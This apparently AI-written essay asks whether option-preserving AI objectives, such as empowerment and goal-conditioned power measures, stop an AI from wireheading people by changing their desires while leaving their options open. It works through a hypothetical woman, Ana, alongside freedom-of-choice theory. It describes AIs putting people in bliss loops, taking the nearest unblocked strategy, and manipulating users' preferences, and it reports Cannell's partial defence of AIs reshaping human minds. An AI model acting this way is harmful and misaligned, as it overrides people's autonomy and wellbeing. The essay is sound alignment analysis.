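# Does preserving people's options prevent wireheading if the motive to use them is removed?

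## How an AI could leave every option open and still wirehead people

Wireheading means raising a person's happiness by acting directly on the brain states that produce it, instead of on the conditions of her life. AISafety.info's *What is wireheading* gives the example of a counter inside someone's head that tracks how satisfied she is. If something turns the counter up, she feels wonderful, but nothing she cared about has changed. The word comes from experiments on rats with electrodes in their pleasure centres, and it now also covers drugs and other methods. Researchers also use it for an AI that tampers with the measurement of its own reward, as in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025), but that is a separate problem from an AI wireheading people.

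The risk of wireheading people arises as soon as someone builds an AI to make them happy. *Happiness*, a section of an online textbook on AI safety, describes AIs that would rate each action with a wellbeing function, which gives every outcome a number for how well off it leaves people. It warns that a powerful AI of this kind might wirehead humanity, since that is the most direct way to raise the number. Rewording the AI's goal doesn't obviously help. An article from the IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies, recounts examples that the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave in 2014. An AI with the goal of making people smile paralyses their faces. If its designers forbid it to touch the facial muscles, it stimulates the part of the brain that controls them. If they change the goal to making people happy, it puts electrodes in their pleasure centres and leaves them on a permanent "bliss loop".

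### What an option-based target protects

Some proposals have the AI protect people's options rather than depend on finding a safe wording. A person's option is a course of action she would succeed in if she tried it.

The idea is closely related to the capability approach, which the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen pioneered. Sen calls the things a person actually does or is, such as seeing friends or being healthy, her functionings. A capability is her real freedom to achieve a functioning, and her capability set is all the combinations of functionings she could achieve. Real freedom takes more than permission. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* (2011) gives the example of a woman who has every legal right to vote but lacks the capability, because her nearest polling station is 200 kilometres away and she has no way to get there. Someone who could easily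 vote but stays at home has the capability without the functioning. Sen thought such unused freedom matters for how well a life is going. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach* explains that this is why fasting differs from starving, even when the two bodies are equally undernourished.

An option-based target is any goal or constraint that scores an AI by what people could do or attain, regardless of what they actually do. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026), inspired partly by Sen, gives a detailed recent example. For each of a wide set of goals a person might have, the AI estimates how likely she would be to attain it, given how she would behave if she had that goal. It then combines these estimates into a measure of her power. It never tries to find out which goal she actually has, which Heitzig and Potham regard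 as an advantage because people's goals change and nobody can reliably infer them from behaviour.

This target looks like a good defence against wireheading, because a person kept in constant bliss has lost almost all her options. On Heitzig and Potham's scale, someone who can be certain of attaining any one of k different goals has log₂ k bits of power, so four such goals give her 2 bits and a single one gives her zero. The designers don't have to list electrodes, drip lines and pods, because all of them reduce her power. The protection can also be very strong. In an earlier version, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) chose their parameters so that taking away one person's last either-or choice outweighs any gain to another person who already has at least one such choice. The target can also make an AI useful. In a small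 simulated world, their robot learned in all five training runs to fetch a key, unlock a door and step out of the human's way, without guessing where the human wanted to go.

### The case of Ana

Suppose Ana has four options each day: rest, study, see friends or travel. An AI changes her brain without asking, and from then on she always rests. All four options remain open. Her friends still want to see her, she can still afford a train ticket, and if she set off for the station she would get there.

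The change could take at least three forms. In contentment, Ana wants nothing more than she has, so a friend's invitation seems kind but unnecessary. In apathy, she still wants to see her friends, and says so, but the want doesn't move her to act. In fixation, she wants to rest so much that she no longer chooses to study or travel. Her days might look the same from outside in all three cases. Each is an example of a removed motive, meaning that her options remain but a change in mood or desire keeps her from taking them up.

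Of the three, only contentment is plainly wireheading. An apathetic Ana may be no happier than before, and a fixated Ana may crave her rest more than she enjoys it. Apathy and fixation still matter here because an AI could cause them by accident or as a step toward making someone happy. The case would be different if Ana had understood what a life of bliss involved and freely chosen it.

The objection to option-based targets then runs as follows.

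1. The target scores only what Ana would attain if she tried, or if she wanted to.
2. Changing her mood or desires leaves those conditionals true.
3. So the change costs the AI nothing on the target.
4. Something else gives the AI a reason to make the change.
5. So the target does not prevent it.

Premises 1 and 2 rely on the fact that an "if" statement can be true even when its condition is never met. "Ana would reach the coast if she tried" can be true even if she will never try again. Heitzig and Potham's measure fits the first premise well, because it adds up Ana's prospects over all her possible goals and gives no extra weight to the one she holds. Suppose that on Monday she wants to travel, and on Tuesday, after the AI has changed her motives, she wants only to rest. The sum is the same on both days, provided that she would still act on a goal of travelling if she had one.

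Premise 2 is most open to attack on that proviso. It seems safe for contentment, where the AI has changed what Ana wants but not her ability to pursue it. Apathy is harder, because the apathetic Ana wants to see her friends but doesn't go. It may therefore be true that she would go if she tried, but false that she would go if she wanted to. A target based on wanting could then register a loss that one based on trying would not. With fixation, a lot depends on whether the imagined wish to travel competes with the craving for rest or replaces it.

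Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, gives a more general reason to doubt that targets of this kind can protect people's desires. *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* (Byrnes, 2026) considers attainable utility preservation, a method that penalizes an AI for changing how well it could pursue a range of other goals. Byrnes objects that such ideas treat people as simply free to choose, when their choices have causes. An AI can act on those causes. Byrnes makes the objection in only a couple of sentences and doesn't work it through for particular measures, but it points to the same gap as Ana's case.

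### Why would an AI do this?

An AI that cares only about options has no evident reason to pacify anyone. Ana has 2 bits of power before the change and, if premise 2 holds, 2 bits after it, so the AI gains nothing by making the change.

If anything, an AI that empowers people might make them more driven. In *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, Cannell (2022) argues that a safe AI needs only to empower people, without learning their values in detail, because knowledge, wealth, health and influence serve nearly any long-term goal. Cannell considers whether such an AI would also want to change people's brains to make them more productive and less interested in socializing, sex or video games, and answers "yes and no". At first, it might persuade people to seek more power for themselves. Later, once human minds had become the bottleneck, it would try to alter some aspects of them, which Cannell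 expects would probably be in people's long-term interest.

A commenter on the essay worried that an AI might brainwash someone to be hungrier for power so that she would gather more resources afterwards. Cannell replied that an AI smarter than humans would do better to create the wealth for her directly. The commenter also worried that the AI would aim for people to pile up resources, never spend them, and want to live that way. Cannell granted that long-term empowerment favours saving over spending, and suggested tuning how heavily the AI discounts the future until it matches human patience. A person who can only accumulate would be a case of fixation, though she would still be active. So an AI devoted purely to empowerment might have some reason to tamper with motives, but it's hard to see why it would produce an Ana who rests all day.

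Removing an AI's incentive to do something doesn't by itself protect people against it. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) deals with "delicate" parts of the world, such as a person's preferences, for which it is hard to write down a good reward and which a motivated agent could easily damage. Its method trains an AI on only those effects of its actions that don't pass through the delicate part. The trained AI then has no incentive to control people's preferences. But it isn't trying to keep them constant or to avoid influencing them either, so it may still change them systematically as a side effect of doing something else. Removing the incentive is enough for safety only if the delicate part is also stable, meaning that unmotivated actions are unlikely to harm it. The paper compares something both delicate and stable to a puzzle box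 that comes apart under the right pressure in the right spots but survives use as a mallet.

Whether human motivation is that sturdy is an empirical question. If it isn't, an AI with no wish to pacify Ana could still do so, perhaps by giving her a soothing companion or handling her errands so smoothly that she gets out of the habit of starting things. Heitzig and Potham's decision rule would do little to prevent this. The higher an action scores on long-term human power, the more likely their AI is to take it, and two actions with equal scores are equally likely. If one of the two would leave Ana listless and the score doesn't reflect that, the AI is as likely to pick it as the harmless one. It would also have no reason to step in if somebody else were pacifying her.

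The danger is clearest when an AI maximizes happiness under a constraint to preserve people's options. Heitzig and Potham mention in passing that an AI could optimize some other quantity while keeping long-term human power from falling over time, or from dropping below its starting level, though they caution that there may be no available plan that satisfies such a rule. They analyse only AIs that act on power alone and don't propose combining the constraint with happiness. But it is an obvious combination to try for anyone who wants a happy population and has read about bliss loops. An example with invented numbers shows what happens to Ana under it.

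| What the AI does | Ana's happiness, out of 10 | Things she would succeed in if she tried |
|---|---|---|
| Helps with her health, work and company | 7 | 4 |
| Seals her in a pod with electrodes | 10 | 1 |
| Changes her brain so that she rests contentedly | 9.5 | 4 |

Without the constraint, the AI picks the pod. If it must keep all four options open, it can't pick the pod, and the brain change scores 2.5 points higher than ordinary help.

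Turning the constraint into a weighted goal doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the AI maximizes happiness plus w times the number of options. The pod scores 10 + w and ordinary help scores 7 + 4w, so any weight above 1 rules out the pod. But the brain change scores 9.5 + 4w, which beats ordinary help by 2.5 points at every weight because both leave the same number of options. Any gain in happiness, however small, would be enough for the AI to choose the brain change. Rewarding the AI for opening up new options doesn't help either, since it can open them and also change Ana's brain.

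Safety researchers call this pattern the nearest unblocked strategy. When a rule forbids an optimizer's top-ranked plan, the optimizer moves to the closest plan the rule doesn't cover. Byrnes worries about this in an AI with two kinds of motivation. One is a direct desire for people to feel more pleasure and less displeasure, which on its own might lead to everyone lying strapped to a table on a heroin drip. The other is a set of softer motives, such as respect for people's preferences and for social norms. Byrnes fears that the desire for pleasure would eventually override the other motives, because preferences and norms can change. The AI could gradually persuade people to accept bliss without ever breaking a norm. Byrnes isn't certain of this, and allows that such an AI might turn out fine.

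Recent papers propose aiming AI at wellbeing, which might give it such a reason. *Positive Alignment* (2026) argues that AI should actively support human flourishing as well as avoid harm, and *Optimising for Flourishing* (2026) would judge AI systems by flourishing metrics. Neither reduces flourishing to pleasure. The metrics in *Optimising for Flourishing* draw on six domains: happiness and life satisfaction, health, meaning and purpose, character, social relationships and financial security. Ana should score badly on at least one of these if she never sees her friends. But the framework builds on surveys, and if she is contented she might well report that her relationships are fine. The proposal would add proxy indicators that can be tracked in real time. Whether these would reveal her isolation depends largely on whether they measure how often she sees people or how she feels about it.

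An AI might also wirehead people for reasons other than their happiness. Farquhar and colleagues point out that a content recommender can perform well by making its users' preferences more predictable instead of catering to their existing tastes. Ana would be about as predictable as a user can be if she wanted only one thing every day.

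## Why measures of freedom of choice leave out desire

Economists and philosophers began measuring freedom of choice long before anyone suggested it as a goal for an AI. They deliberately designed many of their measures to give a person the same score whatever she wants, because if freedom meant being able to do what one wants, someone could make her freer by getting her to want less.

### Berlin's slave and Pettit's doorkeeper

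The philosopher Isaiah Berlin made this argument in *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958), which distinguishes negative freedom, which is about the options open to a person, from positive freedom, which is about whether she is master of her own life. If negative freedom meant only that nobody stops a person from doing what she wants, an owner could free a slave who wants to leave the estate either by unlocking the gate or by teaching him not to want to leave. Berlin thought that the slave might feel free after such teaching but would still not be free.

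The argument also counted against Berlin's own first definition of freedom as the absence of obstacles to a person's desires, which he withdrew in the introduction to *Four Essays on Liberty* (1969). In his revised view, freedom depends on how many doors are open, whether or not anyone wants to go through them. A man who could walk through open doors but prefers to "sit still and vegetate" is no less free. His case is very close to that of Ana, who rests all day with four options open. Berlin's man presumably developed his preference in the ordinary way, but under this definition the origin of a preference doesn't affect how free someone is.

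According to EBSCO's summary *Four Essays on Liberty by Isaiah Berlin*, Berlin held that Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union dealt with the problems that liberty causes, such as dissidents and demonstrations, by eliminating people's desire for liberty. Those governments also took away many options, so they clearly restricted freedom by Berlin's definition. An AI that removed desire but left every option open would be a harder case.

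The political philosopher Philip Pettit took the argument further in *The Instability of Freedom as Noninterference* (2011). He starts from Thomas Hobbes's view that a person is free as long as nothing blocks the option she prefers. Berlin's reply is that a prisoner could then free herself by coming to like her cell, so freedom requires every door to be open, not just the one she wants to use. Pettit agrees, but imagines a doorkeeper who could shut the doors and leaves them open because the prisoner flatters him. If it's absurd to gain freedom by adapting to one's jail, Pettit argues, it's equally absurd to gain it by ingratiating oneself with the jailer. He concludes that freedom also requires that no one have the power to close the doors at will.

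On Pettit's view, Ana was already unfree on Monday because the AI could have closed her options whenever it chose. In an earlier book, *Republicanism* (1997), Pettit also counts the non-rational shaping of someone's desires as interference. So he can object to what the AI did to Ana, but his objection is about the AI's power over her and how it used that power. A simple option-based target would contain only a count of her open options, and nobody could derive the objection from that count.

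### When desire follows the options, and when it goes first

The slave's change of heart is what the political theorist Jon Elster called an adaptive preference. Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster meant a change that happens without the person noticing, as opposed to a deliberate effort to want only what one can have. Adaptive preferences are a problem for anyone who judges a society by how far people get what they want, because people who have stopped wanting what they lack will appear to be doing well.

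Sen made the same point about reported satisfaction. *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985) cites a health survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, in which 48.5% of widowers but only 2.5% of widows described themselves as ill or in indifferent health. Sen took the gap as a sign of how little the widows had come to expect, not of better health. A measure based on capabilities would give a malnourished widow a low score even if she said she was fine.

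Theorists disagree about whether a deprived person's wants can be truly her own. *Adaptive preferences versus internalization in deprivation* (2024) compares the capability approach with self-determination theory, a psychological theory of motivation. According to the paper, the capability approach assumes that people can make values fully their own in deprived conditions, while self-determination theory assumes that they can't. A measure of options avoids this dispute because people can use it without deciding which wants are authentic.

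The widows' desires shrank to fit their shrinking options, whereas the AI removes Ana's desires and leaves her options alone. The usual remedy for adaptive preferences is to make a person's score independent of what she wants, so that losing a desire can't offset losing an option. But this also means that losing a desire can't lower her score.

Elster came close to noticing this. He reasoned that if someone wants to do a thing and is free not to do it, she can't want it merely because she has no alternative. Her want might still have come from some other disreputable process. Ana passes Elster's test because she is free to get up and go to the station, but her wish to rest comes entirely from the AI.

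Still, Berlin's argument doesn't rule out every measure that includes desire. It works only against measures that can go up when a desire disappears. Elster suggested that, other things being equal, a person's freedom depends on the number and importance of the things that she wants to do, is free to do and is free not to do. Suppose that Ana's four options are equally important and that on Monday she wants all of them at one time or another. She scores 4. On Tuesday she wants only to rest, and scores 1. Losing a desire never raises the score on this measure. Teaching the slave not to want to leave doesn't change his score, because he wasn't free to leave and so leaving never counted. However, an AI could raise Ana's score by making her crave whatever options she has.

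### What the formal measures give for Ana

Economists who tried to describe freedom of choice mathematically also had to decide how to treat desire. They rank menus, which are the sets of options open to a person. Ana's menu is {rest, study, friends, travel}.

The best-known result comes from Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*. They proposed three axioms, which Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, restates in roughly this form:

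1. Any two menus with a single option each offer the same freedom.
2. A menu of two options offers more freedom than either option alone.
3. Adding the same new option to two menus, or removing a shared option from both, doesn't change how they rank.

The only ranking that satisfies all three axioms is a count of options. The menus {rest} and {friends} tie by axiom 1, so adding study to both gives {rest, study} and {friends, study}, which tie by axiom 3. In the same way, {study} and {travel} tie, so adding friends to both gives {friends, study} and {friends, travel}, which also tie. {rest, study} therefore ties with {friends, travel}, and similar steps work for any two menus of the same size. By axioms 2 and 3, bigger menus rank above smaller ones.

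None of the axioms refers to preferences, so Ana scores 4 on both Monday and Tuesday. Weakening the axioms doesn't change this. Foster lets an extra option leave freedom unchanged instead of always increasing it, and drops the part of axiom 3 about removing options. This leaves a family of counts that stop rising at some ceiling. With a ceiling of 2, for example, four options offer no more freedom than two. Ana's score is the same before and after the change on all of these counts. Foster traces the whole family to axiom 1, under which a menu with only a wonderful option ranks no higher than a menu with only a dreadful one.

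Foster thinks counting options makes sense if the evaluator knows nothing about the person's preferences, but that an evaluator who knows them and ignores them should explain why. Berlin's slave illustrates one reason, which is that a measure based on preferences can rise when only the preferences change. The standard method in economics scores a menu by its best option, as the person herself ranks them. In Foster's version, the score is the number of alternatives, available or not, that her best available option beats or ties. Suppose that Ana ranks travel first, then friends, then study, then rest, and that only rest is available. Her score is 1, because rest ties with itself and beats nothing. If an AI then changes her brain so that she ranks rest first, rest beats or ties all four alternatives, and her score rises to 4, the same as if all four were available.

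Jones and Sugden (1982), in *Evaluating choice*, and later Pattanaik and Xu (1998), in *On Preference and Freedom*, looked for something in between. They used the preferences a reasonable person might have, whatever the person choosing prefers. In Puppe and Xu's version, from *Essential Alternatives and Freedom Rankings*, an option counts if it would be the best on the menu according to at least one preference in a reference set. Adding "stand in the rain all day" to Ana's menu would raise a plain count to 5, but it would raise this count only if some reasonable person would put it first.

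A reasonable person might put any of Ana's four options first, so again she scores 4 on both days. But this result depends on where the reference set comes from, and Puppe and Xu allow several sources. If the set consists of Ana's own different points of view, the AI has reduced it to one and her score falls to 1. If it consists of the preferences of everyone in her society, changing Ana alone makes little difference, but an AI that pacified the whole population would lower everybody's score. A fixed standard of what is reasonable keeps the score at 4. Fixing the standard protects it well against tampering by an AI but does not protect Ana's motives.

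An AI given such a rule might also be unable to identify the freest menu. To compare two menus, Puppe and Xu pool them and check which one supplies more of the options that count in the pool. They show that this method can rank one menu above a second, the second above a third, and the third above the first. Each menu then ranks below another, so none of the three is the freest.

Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, gives a different reason to value options that go unused. Kreps considers a person who never minds having extra options, and who may prefer two menus combined to either one alone. Such a person chooses as if she were uncertain about her future tastes. Foster describes a simple version by the economist Kenneth Arrow, which gives each possible taste i a probability pᵢ and a utility function uᵢ. The value of a menu A is then

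V(A) = p₁ × (best u₁ in A) + … + pₘ × (best uₘ in A).

Suppose Ana has four options and is equally likely to want any of them most tomorrow. Her favourite will be worth 10 to her, and each of the others 4. The full menu is worth 10, because it always contains her favourite. A menu with only rest on it is worth ¼ × 10 + ¾ × 4 = 5.5, so flexibility is worth 4.5 to her. More generally, flexibility is worth 6 × (1 − p), where p is the probability of her most likely favourite. Once the AI has made sure that she'll want to rest most, p is 1 and flexibility is worth nothing.

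So this measure does respond to the loss of her motives, but in a way that leaves Ana more exposed than before. The full menu is still worth 10 to her, and a menu with only rest is now worth 10 too, so the AI could close the other three doors without reducing the menu's value to her. It wouldn't need to make her taste completely certain. If there were a 97% chance that she'd want to rest, the other doors would be worth only 0.18, and a small saving on trains and libraries would justify closing them.

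| Measure | Monday, all doors open | Tuesday, all doors open | Tuesday, only rest open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of options | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Options a reasonable person might put first | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Alternatives that her own best option beats or ties | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Value of flexibility | 4.5 | 0 | 0 |

Kreps ranks menus for one person with one set of expectations, so a designer who used the drop from 4.5 to zero as a penalty for changing Ana would go beyond his ranking by comparing Monday's figure with Tuesday's. An AI rewarded for the value of flexibility would also have a reason to make Ana fickle, because flexibility is worth most when she is equally likely to want anything. Keeping Monday's probabilities in the formula permanently would protect the doors, since closing them would again lower the score by 4.5, but the score wouldn't change when she lost her motives.

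These figures are for contentment. The result for apathy is different because the formula assumes that a person picks the best option available. Foster shows how much this assumption matters with a case in which a person's mortal enemy picks from the menu for her, so extra options can only hurt her. An apathetic Ana still has four possible favourites but always ends up resting. If the evaluator took this into account, the full menu would be worth 5.5 to her instead of 10, and the lower value would reflect the damage. Removing the other options still wouldn't reduce the menu's value, because she'd get 5.5 either way.

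Economists did consider people who tamper with preferences, but not in their measures of opportunity. Foster, following Sen, separates the opportunity a person has from the process by which she comes to choose. In Foster's example, Jill is a graduate who becomes a teacher. Society might have ruled out civil engineering because she is a woman, a village chieftain might have pressed her into sharing his preferences, or an official might have chosen for her. Foster calls the chieftain's method preference manipulation and treats it as a fault in the process. The opportunity measures assume a process without faults. Foster adds in a footnote that nature, Jill herself or her mother could determine which preference she ends up with, and the measure of her opportunity would be the same. An AI designer who borrows only the opportunity measures therefore omits the part of the theory that covers Ana's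 case.

### Is opportunity worth having whatever one wants?

Robert Sugden, who wrote the 1982 paper with Peter Jones, later gave a fuller defence of leaving desire out in *The Community of Advantage* (Sugden, 2018). The book starts from the finding in behavioural economics that people's preferences are often inconsistent. For example, someone may choose whichever of cake or fruit is at the front of a cafeteria counter. Many economists would try to work out which she really prefers and help her get it, but Sugden doubts that there is always an answer. A person can instead regard all her choices as her own, including those she'll make after her tastes change, and want as much opportunity as possible to act on whatever she turns out to want.

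Sugden's account gives a stronger reason to preserve Ana's options than Kreps's does, because it doesn't depend on predicting what she'll want. If her old tastes came back in ten years, she could still go to the coast. But the account gives no reason to protect her motives. Sugden's ideal person accepts Tuesday's wish to rest as her own, just as she accepted Monday's wish to travel, and she has as much opportunity as before. Sugden had ordinary changes of taste in mind, such as wanting fruit today and perhaps cake tomorrow. It's less clear why Ana should care about opportunities for whatever she might want if an AI has ensured that she could want only one thing.

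Charles Taylor objected to the whole approach in *What's Wrong with Negative Liberty* (1979). He distinguishes the view that freedom consists in what a person could do, which he calls an opportunity concept, from the view that it consists partly in her actually directing her own life, which he calls an exercise concept. He also argues against measuring freedom by counting the acts that are prevented. Communist Albania had banned religious practice but had far fewer traffic lights than London, so anyone who simply counted the acts prevented in each place might conclude that Albanians were freer. Taylor argues that to avoid this conclusion, we have to say that worship matters more than driving through a junction without stopping, which means considering people's purposes.

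Once we consider a person's purposes, their own feelings can be obstacles. Taylor mentions someone whose irrational fear of public speaking keeps her out of a career she'd find fulfilling. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* describes a driver who can take any road he likes but heads for the tobacconist because of a craving he'd rather not have. In one sense, he isn't in control. Some of Berlin's critics think such cases require no second concept of freedom. As Eric Nelson explains in an article excerpted in *Liberty* (2024), they treat these passions as internal obstacles and still define freedom as the absence of obstacles. If they're right, an option-based target could still count options but treat some as closed by the person's own passions.

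On Taylor's view, an apathetic Ana is clearly unfree, because she wants to see her friends and can't get herself to go. Sen also allowed that people may lack the courage to choose as they would like. A fixated Ana resembles the driver, as long as she'd rather be rid of her craving. A contented Ana is a much harder case. Nothing stands between her and anything she wants, and she would say so if asked. Taylor can still call her unfree, because he denies that a person has the last word on what her own purposes are. But then somebody else has to judge what they are. This worried Berlin, since rulers had used positive freedom to repress people in the name of their own liberty. An AI with the authority to make that judgment might drag a woman who is simply happy at home to the station every morning. With Ana, it could at least consult what she wanted on Monday, but it would have no such record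 for a child it had kept contented from birth.

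## What empowerment measures in AI research register when motivation goes

Unlike the economists, AI researchers came to measure options because they wanted a goal that would suit any robot or simulated animal, without a new one having to be written for each body and task. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, observed that chimpanzees seek status, people seek money, and players of board games like Othello seek positions that leave them many moves. Each of these puts them in a situation where one "could do many different things if one wanted to". Klyubin and colleagues called this kind of influence empowerment and showed how to calculate it in bits. Their definition doesn't depend on what the agent actually does, so removing the motive to act leaves empowerment unchanged. Some later definitions do reflect the loss of motive, but they have other problems.

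### Empowerment as a capacity

Klyubin and colleagues take the calculation from information theory. They treat an agent's actions as messages sent into the world, and what it senses some steps later as the messages received. The mutual information between the two is how many bits of information about the action can be learned from what the agent later senses. Suppose Ana picks each of her four options equally often, and each leads reliably to a different evening. Anyone who sees her evening can tell which option she chose that morning, so the mutual information is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If every option led to the same evening, it would be 0.

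Mutual information depends on how reliably different actions lead to different results, but also on how often the agent takes each action. Klyubin and colleagues wanted only the reliability. They therefore defined empowerment as the channel capacity, which is the highest mutual information that any mixture of actions would give:

empowerment = max over p(a) of I(A; S)

Here A is the action, S is the later state, p(a) is the probability of each action and I is the mutual information.

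Ana's empowerment is therefore 2 bits on Monday and still 2 bits on Tuesday, after the AI has changed her so that she always rests. Empowerment is a maximum, reached here by choosing all four activities equally often, and it stays the same even though Ana no longer does so. Klyubin and colleagues describe it as how much the agent "could do in principle", as distinct from the change it actually makes. In one of their examples, an agent on a grid can step in four directions or stay put. It can reach any of 61 squares in five steps, so its empowerment is log₂ 61, or about 5.93 bits, even if it never leaves its starting square.

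They note beside a diagram of the calculation that actions don't depend on the state of the rest of the system, and call this an agent with "free will". In effect, the calculation treats Ana's choices as coming from outside the world that the AI can alter. If the AI cut the nerves to her legs, deciding to walk to the station would no longer get her there, and her empowerment would fall. Her empowerment would not fall if the AI removed her wish to go, because deciding to walk would still get her there. Byrnes complained of the same flaw in attainable utility preservation.

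Empowerment can still fall later, because what Ana does today affects what she can do tomorrow. If she never goes out, her friends may stop inviting her and she may become too unfit to travel. With two options left, her empowerment would be 1 bit. An AI that valued her empowerment over many years would count that as a loss, but it could prevent the loss without restoring her motives, by answering her friends' messages and exercising her muscles while she sleeps. Being active can also reduce later empowerment, since a woman who spends her savings on a long trip may have fewer options next year than one who stayed in bed.

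In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) turned a person's empowerment into a goal for an AI assistant. They start from the same capacity and note that the mixture of actions in the formula is used only for the calculation, not to produce behaviour. In their grid experiment, the assistant sampled 1,000 paths that a person might take and counted the distinct end states. The sampling let the person step into any free neighbouring square and used no information about her goal or habits.

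Ignoring the person's goal had an advantage. In some trials, four blocks trapped a simulated person at the centre of the grid. When the true goal wasn't on its list of candidates, an assistant that guessed the person's goal helped her reach it in only 50 to 55% of trials. In the failures, it had put a block on the goal, and the person then waited next to the block, which gave the assistant no further clue about the goal. The empowering assistant succeeded every time, although the person took more steps to reach the goal.

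Du and colleagues found exact empowerment too slow to compute for a harder task, landing a simulated spacecraft, so they substituted a measure of how widely the craft's final positions varied over ten random flights. When helped by a copilot trained with this measure as a bonus, 20 volunteers landed successfully 33% of the time, compared with 17% without the bonus. The researchers also tested simulated pilots, including one that never touched the controls. The help raised that pilot's rate of successful landings from 5.9% to 9.7%. Because the flights in the calculation are random, a craft in a given position earns the same bonus whether its pilot is an expert or does nothing, so the bonus can't be used to detect that a pilot is idle.

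### Information about what a person actually does

In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) dropped the maximum from the definition of empowerment. Their version, effective empowerment, uses the mutual information under the person's actual behaviour. They did this partly for convenience, since an AI can observe how someone behaves but not every way she might behave. They also wanted the assistant to help people reach the states they want instead of all possible states. Their assistant learns to predict the future from the current situation, both with and without the person's latest action. Its reward is how much the action improves the prediction.

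If Ana always rests, seeing her rest improves nothing, and her score is 0 bits. Suppose instead that she rests on 97% of days and does each of the other three things on 1%. With reliable outcomes, the information in one day's choice is

−0.97 log₂ 0.97 − 3 × 0.01 log₂ 0.01 ≈ 0.04 + 0.20 = 0.24 bits.

If she divided her time equally before the change, her score has fallen from 2 bits to 0.24. An AI with this goal would have a strong reason not to pacify her, and a reason to rouse her if someone else had pacified her.

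Unfortunately, the score measures variety, and variety isn't the same as motive. These are the results for a single day's choice:

| How Ana behaves | Empowerment (bits) | Effective empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Does each of the four things equally often, because she enjoys them all | 2 | 2 |
| Does each equally often, on random impulses | 2 | 2 |
| Rests on 97% of days | 2 | 0.24 |
| Always rests | 2 | 0 |
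| Always studies, because she is determined to become a doctor | 2 | 0 |
| Can only rest | 0 | 0 |

An AI that maximized effective empowerment could meet its objective by making Ana impulsive. It would also have a reason to distract a determined student from her books. The problem gets worse if the AI has a lot of information about people's circumstances, because Myers and colleagues measure the information that an action adds to the current state of the world. Suppose Ana travels whenever it's sunny and studies whenever it rains. An AI that can see the weather can predict how she'll spend the day, so her choice adds no information. Even if she has good reasons for her choice, she scores 0, the same as someone who can't act at all.

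Myers and colleagues prove a link between their measure and what people want. For an AI that looks far enough ahead, the square root of effective empowerment is at most a constant times the average reward the person gets, so a high score guarantees a fairly high reward. The proof assumes that any state can eventually be reached from the starting point, and that the person's possible goals are spread evenly over all states. Ana breaks the second assumption on Tuesday, when she wants only one thing. A low score also doesn't imply a low reward, so Ana could be getting everything she now wants with a score of 0.

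Part of their explanation describes capacity rather than mutual information. They equate the mutual information with the distance between a person's average future and the most different future that one of her actions could bring about. That is correct for someone who chooses her actions with the probabilities that maximize the mutual information. It fails for Ana, whose average future is a day of rest. A day at the coast is very different from that, yet the mutual information is 0. An AI built to measure this distance would therefore give her a high score, while one that used the formula would give her 0.

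Their experiments don't show what happens to motives. They used simulated people, first on the grid with up to ten blocks and then in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking video game. In a cramped kitchen, their assistant scored 91 points, compared with 69 for one that acted at random and 5 for the method of Du and colleagues. That is a good result for an assistant that never tries to guess anyone's goal. But it could only move blocks, ingredients and dishes, so it couldn't change what its partner wanted.

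Effective empowerment may be safer as a warning sign than as a goal. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) uses it to detect harm to bystanders when an AI assists somebody else. In its example, a bystander's actions could lead to different futures before the AI steps in, but afterwards they all lead to the same one, so the mutual information falls. Ana's mutual information falls because she now always acts the same way, although other actions would still have different results. An auditor could tell the cases apart by also calculating capacity, which drops for the bystander but stays at 2 bits for Ana. The auditor would still have to find out whether someone with 2 bits of capacity and 0 bits of effective empowerment has lost her motives or has made up her mind.

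### Counting the goals a person could attain

Heitzig and Potham object that channel capacity has no clear interpretation in terms of attaining goals. Their alternative is a form of goal-conditioned power.

For each goal g, they define a goal-attainment capability C. This is the probability that the person would attain g if she had it as her goal, with a discount for delay. Her individual power combines these figures over all her possible goals:

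I = log₂ (sum of C^ζ over all goals)

The exponent ζ (zeta), which is greater than 1, makes reliable options count for more. Heitzig and Potham suggest a value of 2. With ζ = 2, someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has log₂(1² + 1²) = 1 bit, while someone who can choose among four goals but attains the chosen one only half the time has log₂(4 × 0.5²) = 0 bits.

C depends on how well the AI expects people to pursue their goals. Heitzig and Potham mostly use a standard model with a rationality parameter β (beta). At high β, a person nearly always picks the action that best serves her goal. At β = 0, she picks at random. If she has k options and each is certain to attain a different goal, the chance that she picks the right one is e^β / (e^β + k − 1). With four options, ζ = 2 and no discount for delay, Ana's power is

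I = log₂ (4 × [e^β / (e^β + 3)]²).

The AI's world model could describe what happened to Ana in several ways. It might represent her as having a new goal, which she pursues as competently as before. Her power then stays the same, because the sum covers all four goals whichever one she has. The model might instead represent β as having fallen. Both versions of Heitzig and Potham's work also allow a third description, in which she acts partly by deliberate choice and partly by habit. Suppose habit sends her to bed on a fraction ν (nu) of days, whatever her goal, and she chooses perfectly on the other days. She would then always attain the goal of resting and would attain each of the other three with probability 1 − ν, so her power would be log₂(1 + 3(1 − ν)²).

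| How the AI's model describes Ana on Tuesday | Her power (bits) |
|---|---|
| She has a new goal and pursues it perfectly | 2 |
| She is slightly erratic (β = 5) | 1.94 |
| She is very erratic (β = 1) | −0.15 |
| She acts at random (β = 0) | −2 |
| Habit makes her rest half the time | 0.81 |
| Habit makes her rest nine-tenths of the time | 0.04 |
| Habit always makes her rest | 0 |

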